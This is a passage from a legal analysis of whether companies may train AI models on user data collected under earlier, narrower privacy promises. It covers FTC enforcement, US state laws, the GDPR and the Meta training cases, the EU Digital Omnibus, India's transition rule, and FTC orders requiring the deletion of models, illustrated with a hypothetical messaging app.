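In April and December 2020, 1Health posted new policies that allowed sharing with pharmacies, supermarket chains and supplement makers, among others. The policies applied to everyone, including people who had bought a test years before and never returned. The company took no other step to notify them. In *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc*, the FTC alleged that the change was unfair, not that it was deceptive, probably because 1Health had only ever promised to post the new version and had done so. The FTC gave no weight to the clause containing that promise, though a contract lawyer might have seen it as a defence.

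The FTC also acknowledged that 1Health had not yet shared any data under the new policies, but it brought the count because the company could start at any time without telling anyone. It alleged that unauthorised access to health data can lead to discrimination and to economic or reputational harm. This is a weak basis for saying that the change "caused or is likely to cause" substantial injury, since nobody had gained access to any data through it. (A separate part of the case concerned health and genetic files that 1Health had left publicly accessible online.) If the FTC's theory is right, a company can violate Section 5 by adopting retroactive AI terms before it trains any model under them.

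1Health settled in 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the FTC, it paid $75,000 and may not share health data with third parties without affirmative express consent, whether customers provided the data before or after the 2020 changes. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires people to show agreement, such as by a clear affirmative action, after a disclosure that is difficult to miss and separate from the privacy policy and terms of service. Closing a notice does not count as consent, and neither does a choice made through an interface designed to steer people. If the business is sold, transferring the health data to the buyer is exempt from the consent requirement only if the buyer agrees to honour the policy in force when 1Health collected the data, and to ask the people concerned before applying a materially different one.

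### From sharing data to training on it

All three companies had changed their terms to disclose data to outsiders, whereas most AI companies propose to keep their users' messages in-house and use them for something new. FTC staff linked the two practices in a post that Crowell & Moring's *Again, AI Does Not Change The Law* (2024) dates to 13 February 2024. The post warned AI companies and others against changing their terms quietly, cited Gateway and 1Health, and listed AI training alongside sharing with third parties as an example of a "more permissive" data practice.

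The staff wrote that it "may be unfair or deceptive" to adopt such a practice and tell consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". Read narrowly, this covers only companies that try to hide the change. Further down, the staff wrote that a business that collects data under one set of commitments cannot "unilaterally renege" on them afterwards, which would also cover a company that announced its change openly and ignored objections. Neither passage settles whether the practice is unfair or deceptive when a company gives clear notice and an opt-out.

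Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024) advised clients to follow the stricter reading, under which a retroactive material change needs affirmative consent. Without consent the change is unfair, and it is also deceptive if the company had promised to tell people about material changes and did not. This reading matches the pleadings in Gateway and 1Health, and a company that follows it should face little risk of FTC action.

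The post itself has no legal force. It credits six staff members, and the commissioners did not vote on it. *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws?*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that even a formal policy statement is nonbinding guidance. The FTC can make binding trade regulation rules, but that takes about seven years. The post was still on the FTC's website at the end of May 2026, which shows only that nobody had removed it. The agency does withdraw guidance from earlier administrations, and Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* reports one such case.

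The FTC's 2022 case against Twitter is a better guide to in-house use than any of the three cases above. Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used them to help advertisers target those users. It paid $150 million. The FTC and the Justice Department treated this as deception at the time of collection, so the case did not depend on a change of terms. But it shows that a company can violate Section 5 by using data for an undisclosed purpose, even if it does not share the data.

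### What courts have tested

Gateway, Facebook and 1Health all settled, so no judge decided whether applying a new privacy policy to old data is unfair. The FTC has treated it as unfair since 2004, under Republican and Democratic leadership, and companies take that into account when they plan. A company could still dispute the FTC's position in court.

The closest court ruling involves Orkin, a pest control company that sold termite contracts letting customers renew their protection each year for a fixed fee. In 1980 it raised the fee on more than 200,000 of these contracts. The FTC found this unfair, and in 1988 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. The extra charge was small for each customer, but the charges totaled more than $7 million. The ruling supports the general idea that a company can act unfairly by breaking a standard promise to a very large group. However, the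 injury in that case was financial, and the FTC could calculate the total.

Judges have asked for more when the injury is a loss of privacy. In May 2023, a federal judge in Idaho dismissed the FTC's complaint against the location data broker Kochava because the agency had not alleged enough to show that selling the data was likely to harm people. He let an amended complaint proceed in February 2024. The FTC would probably find it harder to show likely harm from AI training, since Kochava was selling its data to others and training alone doesn't involve a sale.

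### The change of direction since 2025

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025, the agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. This was its first step under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

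In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr's tool, which could generate detailed customer reviews from very little input, gave users the means to deceive others and was itself unfair. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two remaining commissioners concluded that the original complaint had never described a violation. In their view, it showed no injury or likelihood of one because it did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with the tool. They also found that it offered no evidence that the harm outweighed the benefits of a tool with legitimate uses. They reasoned that an order that corrected no violation helped nobody and so unduly burdened innovation.

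The Rytr decision does not concern training data, and Rytr had broken no promise to its users, so the decision would be little help on the deception test to a company that had broken one. Its reasoning on unfairness would help such a company more. Commissioners who insist that a complaint allege injury would probably not bring the 1Health count today against a company that had changed its policy but not yet used the data.

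The OkCupid case of March 2026 fits this reading, since the FTC filed a single count of deception over photos the site had shared. ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes the case as a return to an older style of enforcement. The current commissioners still care about privacy promises, but the FTC now seems more likely to act on a broken promise than on the unfairness of a new policy.

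X Corp., formerly Twitter, is testing how far the new direction goes. On 15 May 2026 it asked the FTC to set aside or modify the 2022 order, and on 3 June the agency opened the request to public comment. X says the order is blocking its AI work, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026), although the Grok models already train on US users' posts by default. In *X’s FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Budington (2026) objects that a new name should not release a company from its privacy obligations. Setting aside X's order would be a bigger step than setting aside the Rytr order, because X's order rests on the alleged misuse of real users' data.

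### State laws

State rules matter more when the FTC is less active, and some of them explicitly cover old data. In December 2024 Oregon's Department of Justice, headed by the state attorney general, issued guidance on how existing Oregon law applies to AI. Under the guidance, developers cannot legitimise training on previously collected personal data by retroactively changing their privacy notice or terms of use, and they need affirmative consent for any secondary or new use. The guidance bases this on the Oregon Consumer Privacy Act, which also gives companies 15 days to stop processing someone's data after they revoke consent. The guidance does not bind judges, but companies have good reason to follow it because only the attorney general can enforce the Act.

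In other states, the test is whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Under the Colorado Privacy Act, a company needs consent to process personal data for purposes that are not reasonably necessary to, or compatible with, the purposes it specified. California's privacy regulations similarly require consent for uses the consumer would not reasonably expect. A messaging company could plausibly argue that training a spam filter on messages is part of running the service, but the argument is much weaker for training a general-purpose chatbot that it sells to others.

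Minnesota's law, in force since July 2025, is closer to an opt-out. A company that materially changes its privacy practices must notify the people affected and give them a reasonable opportunity to withdraw consent to materially different uses of data it already holds. Someone who ignores the notice may therefore lose protection they would have kept in Oregon.

Since January 2025, the definition of personal information in the California Consumer Privacy Act has also included information in AI systems that can output it. A Californian's right to have a company delete their information may therefore extend to a trained model as well as the files it was trained on. The legislature did not explain how a company should delete information from a model's weights, or how easily a model must produce the information before the definition applies.

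Enforcement has so far concentrated on more familiar practices. FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million to settle the California Privacy Protection Agency's claims that it shared website visitors' information with advertisers without telling the visitors or letting them opt out, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*.

Federal officials have tried to limit state AI laws, but their effort mostly concerns model outputs, and a rule about consent to training does not require a model to produce different ones. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' outputs towards undisclosed objectives. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order that told the agency to explain how Section 5 overrides state laws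 requiring changes to "truthful outputs". *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), from the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, argues more broadly that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law".

### The messaging app under the two tests

If the invented company had edited its terms silently, the FTC could reuse much of the Gateway complaint. The company promised 8 million people that it would use their content only to run the service, then trained Model A on 20 billion tokens of that content without asking. That is deception, and the change clause does not excuse it. The FTC presumes that express promises are material, so the company would need evidence to rebut that presumption if it argued that the promise was immaterial because few people read the terms.

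The email with a 30-day opt-out is a closer case, except for the 400,000 people who opted out. If the email said that opting out would keep their messages out of training, that became a second false statement when the company trained Model A on their 1 billion tokens. This count resembles the one about Facebook's "Old Settings", and the current commissioners appear most willing to bring this kind of case.

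The other 7.6 million did nothing, so none of them gave affirmative express consent by the standard in the 1Health order. But the company never signed that order, so a judge would apply each element of the statute instead. The judge might treat users who read the email differently from those who never saw it, because only the first group could reasonably have avoided the training.

| Users who joined under the old promise | Silent edit | Email with a 30-day opt-out |
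|---|---|---|
| 400,000 objectors | Strong deception claim | Strong deception claim |
| Silent users who opened the email | Strong deception claim | Weak unfairness claim, because they could have opted out |
| Silent users who never saw the email | Strong deception claim | Better unfairness claim, if the FTC can show injury |

The unfairness claims would depend on whether people suffered a substantial injury. The company should find out whether Model A can reproduce people's messages, since that would expose private conversations to strangers, much as Facebook exposed friend lists. If it cannot, the FTC would have to argue that 7.6 million people were substantially injured just by losing control over how the company used their words. No court has accepted this argument for AI training, and the Rytr decision suggests that the present commissioners might not make it.

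The company would also point to the benefits of Model A, but only the benefits of including the messages are relevant, because the company could have trained the model on the other 99.8% of its data. It could answer that private conversations taught the model something the rest of the data did not. That might help on this element, but it would make it harder for the company to claim elsewhere that the messages were too few to matter.

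Oregon's rule is simpler to apply. The company needs a clear yes from each contributor in the state before it trains on their old messages, and the email did not ask for one. Asking all 8 million users for consent would be easier to carry out and defend than separating out Oregon users, because people move and Oregon users are quoted in other people's replies. Until they answer, the company should treat all 20 billion tokens as affected.

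## Checking the use of old data against data protection law

The GDPR puts the burden of showing compliance on the controller, the company that decides why and how to process personal data. A European user who objects to AI training does not have to show that the new terms failed to bind them or that the training injured them. The controller must be able to show that the training had a legal basis and was compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. It must also show that it told people in time, that they could object, and that it had a special justification for using any sensitive data. A controller that fails any one of these requirements breaches the regulation, whatever its terms of service allow.

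### Purpose limitation

The purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) GDPR requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not to process it later in a way incompatible with them. A company may adopt a new purpose if people consent to it or a specific law allows it. Otherwise, the company has to assess compatibility under Article 6(4), considering how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

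The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in 2022 to Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied subscribers' data into a test database after a server fault. The court looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the new one, and found one between providing the subscription and fixing errors. Training a spam filter on users' messages might pass this test, but training a general-purpose chatbot on them probably would not. The results would probably be similar under Colorado's compatibility rule.

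A company cannot get around the test by describing the new purpose vaguely. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed AI training in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The board told authorities to expect some detail even early in development, including the type of model, what it should be able to do, and whether the company means to sell it.

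Article 5(1)(b) treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the company has suitable safeguards. Because AI developers publish research, some will be tempted to classify their commercial training runs as research too. Whether they can depends largely on how the law defines research.

### Why consent has to come first

Article 6(1)(a) of the GDPR allows processing when a person "has given" consent, and the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent rely on that past tense to conclude that consent must come before the processing starts. Strictly speaking, nobody can give retroactive consent under the GDPR. If a company trains a model in March and its users agree in June, their agreement can cover what the company does from June onwards, but not the March training.

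Consent also requires a clear affirmative act. The Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked doesn't count, so an email that gives people 30 days to opt out produces no consent from anyone who ignores it. The American judges disagreed over whether customers had seen the email, but that question matters little here, because a user who read it and did nothing has not consented either.

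Under the EDPB's guidelines, a company that relied on invalid consent can't retroactively switch to legitimate interest as its legal basis. A company has to tell people its legal basis when it collects their data, and their rights depend on that basis. They can withdraw consent at any time without giving a reason, whereas the right to object has conditions. Switching afterwards would take away a right the company had told people they had. It can choose a different basis for a new purpose if it does so before the new processing starts and tells people.

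Many services never asked for consent to handle messages, because they process them to perform their contract with the user. That legal basis doesn't cover training a chatbot, since a service can deliver messages without one. A company that doesn't want to ask for consent therefore has to rely on legitimate interest.

Under Article 7(3), people who consented to training can later withdraw their consent. Withdrawal does not make the earlier processing unlawful, so a training run that finished while the consent was in force stays lawful. But the company must stop processing the data on the basis of that consent, which means leaving it out of the next run, and under Article 17 it must erase the data if it has no other legal ground for keeping it. It is less clear whether the company may keep using the existing model. The EDPB holds that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.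 If the likelihood of extracting a person's data from the model is more than insignificant, running it is still processing and needs its own legal basis after the withdrawal.

### Legitimate interest and what people expected

Legitimate interest lets a company process data without consent if it passes three tests, and the EDPB's opinion describes how each applies to AI. The first requires the interest to be lawful, clearly articulated and real. This is easy to satisfy, and the EDPB gives building a conversational assistant as an example of such an interest.

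The processing must also be necessary, which it is not if the company could achieve its aim with a model that involves no personal data. Authorities should look at how much data the company wants and whether a less intrusive alternative would work just as well. Finally, the person's interests and rights must not override the company's interest. Old data causes the most trouble in this balancing test.

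Recital 47 of the GDPR (recitals explain a law's articles and guide their interpretation) refers to what a person could reasonably expect "at the time and in the context of the collection" of the data. For a message sent in 2015, the relevant expectations are those of 2015, which a later notice cannot change. Hardly any users then would have imagined a company training a chatbot on their messages.

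The EDPB says these expectations depend on factors such as whether the data was public, the person's relationship with the company, the type of service and its privacy settings, and whether people know their data is online. It adds that neither mentioning training in a privacy policy nor meeting the GDPR's transparency rules is enough by itself to create an expectation.

However, the EDPB says only that people's expectations play a "key role" in the balancing test. A company can still pass the test when people did not expect the training, if the data are fairly harmless and its safeguards are strong. The safeguards the EDPB suggests include replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, leaving a reasonable gap between assembling a dataset and training on it so that people can exercise their rights, and offering an opt-out that goes further than the law requires. Measures the GDPR already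 requires don't count as extra safeguards. A later notice with a good opt-out therefore helps a company with old data as a safeguard, but the company should not present it as proof that people expected the training.

The Court of Justice accepted in its 2023 ruling on Meta's use of data for advertising that improving a product could be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of the processing, its effect on users and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it. The case involved Meta tracking people across other websites and apps, so it does not settle how the law treats posts that users published themselves.

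### Notice and the right to object

Article 13(3) requires a company to tell people about a new purpose before processing their data for it. A company relying on legitimate interest must also draw their attention to the right to object, clearly and separately from other information. The company must also inform people who are mentioned in messages but have never used the app, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB wants companies to rely on this exception only when they fully meet its conditions.

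Article 21 gives people a narrower right to object than most opt-out buttons do. A person must object on grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. For direct marketing, the right is unconditional. A company that lets anyone opt out of AI training without giving a reason offers more than Article 21 requires, and it can cite this in the balancing test.

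### Sensitive data and private messages

Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public", and legitimate interest is not an exception.

Any large collection of human conversation contains sensitive data. In its 2023 Meta ruling, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects mixed data in bulk and cannot separate the items, the ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Read literally, the ruling would make it unlawful to train on almost any large archive of messages without explicit consent.

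The ePrivacy Directive also protects private messages, and since late 2020 it has covered messaging apps as well as telephone companies. It forbids anyone other than the users to store or monitor communications without the consent of the users concerned, with some exceptions, such as what is technically necessary to deliver them. The company could argue that this protects messages only in transit and not in an archive years later. But if the directive applies, the company needs consent from everyone in the conversation and could not rely on legitimate interest under the GDPR instead.

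### Meta's two attempts

Public posts on Meta's platforms have been the main test of retroactive training in Europe, because Facebook posts go back about two decades. According to law professor Pesch's *AI hot mess*, Meta told the Irish DPC about its plans in March 2024. In June, it emailed users about a new privacy policy that would take effect on 26 June. Pesch found the email cryptic, and the form for objecting was so well hidden that media outlets published instructions for finding it.

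On 6 June the privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, announced complaints in 11 countries. It objected that the policy covered non-public data as well as public data, and that users had no effective right to be forgotten. A few days later, Meta said it would train only on public content and leave out minors. The DPC then asked for a delay, and Meta paused. (In August the DPC took X to court over similar training of its Grok model.)

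Meta tried again on 14 April 2025, announcing that from 27 May it would train on adults' public posts and comments and on people's interactions with its AI features. This included old posts. Users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private. Pesch notes that an objection affected only future use of the data.

On 12 May, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction. It argued that legitimate interest could not justify the training, that Meta would be processing health data without explicit consent, and that mixing Facebook and Instagram data breached the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest platforms. Two days later, noyb announced a cease-and-desist letter and said it was considering a European class action.

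The court rejected the association's application in full on 23 May 2025 (case 15 UKl 2/25). Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025), a law firm's account that welcomes the ruling, describes how the judges applied the three tests. They accepted that Meta's commercial interest in building generative AI was legitimate and that the company needed broad data from the EU to make a model that fits Europe's languages and cultures. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the judges also found it credible that the alternatives Meta had considered, such as synthetic data, would not work as well.

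In the balancing test, the judges considered it important that the posts were already public, which would make it less serious if a model repeated them. Meta also removed direct identifiers such as names and telephone numbers. The judges found that an average user could easily object and that six weeks was long enough to decide.

According to Taylor Wessing, the judges held that users could expect AI training on what they posted from 26 June 2024 onwards, because Meta had announced its plans by then. This reasoning does not cover earlier posts, but the judges let Meta use those too, evidently because they considered that publicity and safeguards made up for users' not having expected it. Taylor Wessing adds that, in the judges' view, people are more likely to expect training that improves the product they use than training for a separate product like Meta's AI.

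The judges held that people who publicly post sensitive facts about themselves have made them public for the purposes of Article 9. For sensitive facts that others had posted about someone, they borrowed an approach from the Court of Justice's case law on search engines. Meta did not have to find and exclude such data in advance, but a person could ask for its removal. This considerably relaxes the 2023 ruling on mixed data. The comparison with search engines is not obviously right, because a search engine can stop listing a page, but a trained model has no entry for the page that Meta could remove.

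Pesch criticises the court for relying on informal statements from a Meta manager as if they were formal declarations under threat of prosecution, and for giving too much weight to a one-page press release that the DPC issued the night before the hearing and that cited no provision of the GDPR. Pesch also reports, from two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the association's side, that the judges had expressed the opposite opinion there to the one in their judgment. Hamburg's data protection authority announced at the hearing that it would act to stop the training in Germany, but dropped the plan after the judgment for the sake of a consistent European position. Meta began training on 27 May.

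SOMI, a Dutch foundation, applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein for a similar injunction on 27 June, a month after training had started. On 12 August 2025 the court dismissed the application as inadmissible because the matter was not urgent enough, so it did not rule on whether the training complied with the GDPR.

These rulings protect other companies less than law firms' headlines suggest. The Cologne judges examined the case only summarily, as courts do in urgent proceedings, and neither court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the GDPR. *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis* (Newman, 2026) reports that, according to one of the DPC's commissioners, the regulator can still examine whether AI companies have applied the balancing test correctly. The Cologne court's reasoning also depends heavily on the posts being public.

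### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Its Article 88c would have recognised developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have had to pass the necessity and balancing tests, minimise data and give people an unconditional right to object.

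At first, the member states explicitly rejected Article 88c in a draft of 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The clause returned as Article 88bis in September, under Ireland's Council presidency. Member states' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

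According to the German paraphrase in Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Article 88bis lets a company process personal data when developing and operating an AI system or model on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). The balancing test still applies because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). Safeguards and the Article 21 right to object would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis. This right to object is weaker in one respect than the Commission's unconditional right, since Article 21 lets a company refuse an objection.

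A separate exception would cover sensitive data that ends up in training data incidentally. A company could not collect such data on purpose and would have to delete what it found. If deletion was technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement issued two days after the vote, called the agreement a "digital expropriation". The group's objection is that processing data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, so companies could use everything they had collected over past decades, including old chats and data about people who were never their customers. It argues that the references to safeguards add nothing, because those duties apply anyway.

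The point about safeguards is mostly right, at least for companies that rely on legitimate interest, which must already give people the right to object. The word "automatically" is too strong if the balancing test still applies, which is how Cornelißen reads the text. Authorities already accept building an AI assistant as a legitimate interest, so Article 88bis would mainly confirm the easiest of the three tests. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concluded that the Commission's version "clarifies, but it does not transform".

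ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's education unions on the September draft, raises the more persuasive worry. The unions fear that naming AI in the law would create a presumption in its favour and tilt the balance in every later case. The Cologne court already read the GDPR in the light of the EU's AI policy, and a court like it might well treat Article 88bis as another reason to side with the company.

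Supporters want legal certainty. In September, a group of mostly Central and Eastern European business associations argued in IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026) that smaller developers faced long, costly and uncertain assessments, and that countries would interpret the rules differently unless the law named AI. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) reported that Aura Salla, a centre-right Finnish MEP who shares responsibility for the file in Parliament, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. But if companies still have to do the balancing test, they still face an uncertain assessment, so the article can provide certainty only to the extent that it weakens the test, which is what its opponents fear.

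Governments also disagreed. According to Ströbele Romero, Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not single out one technology. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), though Germany's complaints were largely about other parts of the package.

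Article 88bis would supply a legal basis, but purpose limitation is a separate requirement, so a company that trains on old data should still have to pass the compatibility test. Companies may then try to describe their training as scientific research. IVSZ complained that the Council's September draft had made this harder by requiring research to be autonomous and independent and by moving the mention of commercial interests out of the definition.

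None of this is law yet. Rudl reported that Parliament was expected to settle its position in February 2027. It can start negotiating a final text with the Council only after that. Salla's co-negotiator, the Estonian social democrat Marina Kaljurand, has said she will accept no compromises on data protection.

### India's rule on earlier consent

When the GDPR took effect in 2018, companies could keep relying on older consent only if it already met the new standard. India chose a more lenient transition. Under section 5(2) of its Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, a company that obtained consent before the Act commenced must send the person a notice as soon as reasonably practicable. The notice must describe the data and the purpose of processing it, and explain how to withdraw consent and complain. The company may then keep processing the data until the person withdraws consent.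 The main duties apply from May 2027, under the timetable the government published in November 2025.

If an Indian user does not respond to such a notice, the old consent therefore remains valid, even if the company obtained it in a way that would fail the Act's test for new consent. The consent covers only the purpose the person agreed to, so it does not permit AI training in general. A new purpose needs new consent, given through a clear affirmative action. The difficult cases will be old consents with vague purposes, such as "improving our services", which a company might stretch to cover training a chatbot.

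The Act also excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, so Meta would not have needed the Cologne court's reasoning to train on Indian users' own public posts. The Act still covers private messages.

### The messaging app under the GDPR

Suppose now that the 8 million people who joined under the old promise live in the EU.

| Question | Silent edit of the terms | Email with a 30-day opt-out |
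|---|---|---|
| Compatible purpose | No | Very unlikely |
| Legal basis | None that would hold | Legitimate interest, which the old promise probably defeats |
| Notice | Missing | Adequate if it explained the training and the right to object |
| Sensitive data | No exception applies | No exception applies |
| Right to object | Users could not use it in time | 400,000 used it and the company ignored them |

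If the company made Meta's argument, it would lack most of the facts that persuaded the Cologne judges. The messages were private, what users told a friend about an illness was not "manifestly made public", and the company kept using the data of people who had objected. The company's own promise is the best evidence of what users expected. It is also harder for the company to argue that it needed the messages, because they were a tiny share of Model A's training data.

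Whether the 7.6 million silent users had opened the email or the app mattered under contract law, but it makes almost no difference under data protection law, because none of them consented. The affected data is all 20 billion tokens. If Article 88bis became law in the form the Council agreed, the company would have a better argument for using the silent users' 19 billion tokens. It would still have to overcome its promise, the compatibility test and the rules on private communications. Its use of the objectors' 1 billion tokens would remain very hard to defend.

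The sound way for the company to use the old messages is to ask users for explicit consent. If 2 million of the 8 million agreed, at an average of 2,500 tokens each, the company could use about 5 billion tokens in its next training run. It would first have to remove replies from people who had not agreed. A user who consented in June and withdrew in September could keep their messages out of later runs, but a July run would remain lawful. The consent would not cover Model A, which the company had already trained without it.

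## What US regulators have ordered companies to delete

In the United States, the FTC has mostly decided whether a company that trained on old data without permission must delete the data, the models or neither. Since 2019 it has required several companies to delete models along with the data behind them, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. The name comes from disgorgement, a court order that makes wrongdoers hand over their profits, though in these cases the models are deleted rather than handed over. Several of the FTC's orders use the term "affected work product" for the models and algorithms that must be deleted.

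### The first order

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling company, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. In 2014 the company worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a University of Cambridge researcher whose Facebook app paid people a few dollars to fill in surveys. Users were told that the app would not download their names "or any other identifiable information", but it collected their Facebook IDs and data from 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan trained an algorithm on users' survey answers and the pages they had liked, then used it to score the personalities of their friends, who had not taken the surveys.

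After press reports in December 2015, Facebook had demanded that this data be deleted, and Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate had certified that they complied. Commissioner Noah Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*, found that other people or companies still had the data, or models based on it.

The FTC's *Final Order* gave Cambridge Analytica ten days from its effective date to delete the Facebook data. The deletion had to cover everything the company had made that originated in the data, even partly, and the order expressly mentioned algorithms and equations. The company also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything that came from it, and to swear within 30 days that the deletion was complete. But the company had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, so nobody contested the clause.

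### The Everalbum order, clause by clause

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021), the company added a feature in February 2017 that grouped photos by the faces in them. A July 2018 help page told users that face recognition was off unless they enabled it, but for users in most places it was on by default until April 2019, and they could not turn it off. Everalbum also told people who deactivated their accounts that it would delete their photos, but it kept them indefinitely. It used faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology on four occasions, and included the result of one of these in the services it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

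The FTC alleged two counts of deception, and Everalbum settled without admitting them. The terms are in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, and the order became final on 7 May 2021.

The order covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users, which includes ordinary photos of an identifiable person's face. It sets no minimum share, so it would cover a model trained on millions of public images and one user's photos. It also makes no exception for users who had agreed. Commissioner Rohit Chopra noted in a statement published with the FTC's analysis that Everalbum had taken greater care with people in Illinois, Washington and Texas, where state laws protect biometric data. Everalbum would still have had to delete a model trained only on consenting users from those states.

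The order gave Everalbum 30 days, until 6 June 2021, to delete the photos and videos of everyone who had asked to deactivate an account. The company had 90 days, until 5 August, to delete its models and its users' face embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe faces so that software can compare them. The order did not require it to delete the photos of people who still had accounts.

Everalbum could keep the embedding of any user who gave express consent by the ninetieth day, but it would have had to delete the models even if every user had consented by then. The FTC did not explain the difference. One likely reason is that an embedding describes a single person, who can consent alone, whereas a model is trained on everyone's photos. The rule on models also gives companies less reason to train first and seek consent afterwards.

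Before the company uses a consumer's biometric information to create an embedding or to "train, develop, or alter" a face recognition model, the order requires it to disclose every purpose separately from its privacy policy or terms, and then obtain affirmative express consent. The clause covers only face recognition and exempts products offered solely to users outside the United States. Unlike the later 1Health order, it does not define what counts as consent.

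Legal holds are the main exception to deletion. Everalbum could keep anything, including models, that a government agency had requested or that a law or court required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit. It had to describe what it was keeping and why, and it had to swear that it had deleted the material within 30 days after the duty to keep it ended. A model ordered deleted could therefore remain in storage for years, although it is hard to see how else the rule could work.

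The order does not mention customers who had already received the models. It binds the company, its staff and people in "active concert or participation" with them who know about the order, which probably excludes a business that had only bought a licence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a free-market legal group, asked whether the requirement destroys a company's intellectual property rights or only stops it from using them, and how far it extends to derived models and algorithms. A model that Everalbum had fine-tuned from one trained on Ever photos would seem to count as developed "in part" with those photos. It is less clear whether a model trained only on the older model's outputs would count.

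The FTC accepted statements sworn under penalty of perjury as proof of deletion. It could also demand records on ten days' notice and interview staff, and Everalbum had to file a sworn compliance report after a year. The order did not require an outside audit or a technical test of the remaining models.

### What Paravision reported

The FTC does not normally publish companies' compliance reports unless somebody requests them. The World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asked it to publish Everalbum's report, and the FTC agreed in a letter of 6 May 2021, according to the group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, filed the report on 5 May 2022.

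In its report, Paravision covered the deletion in one sentence, saying that it had submitted its written statements on time and that these confirmed the deletion of the data the order covered. It did not list the models, give their number or explain how it had identified them, so the report gives almost no information about how a company finds and destroys its affected models.

The report gives more detail about the products that replaced them. Paravision wrote that it trained the technology it sells only on public datasets, on images from employees who had consented in writing, and on images bought from suppliers outside the United States and the European Economic Area whose contracts require them to obtain consent. There is no evidence that its engineers started any newer model from the weights of one trained on Ever photos, but the report does not rule it out.

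The deletion may not have hurt the company much. By the time the FTC finalised the settlement, Paravision said it had already deleted the data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. It had closed the Ever app in September 2020. In the 2022 report, Paravision described its technology as one of the highest ranked, in the United States and globally, in several face recognition vendor tests. A company with the money to buy new images could evidently recover, partly because its engineers kept what they had learned from building the old models.

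### Later orders

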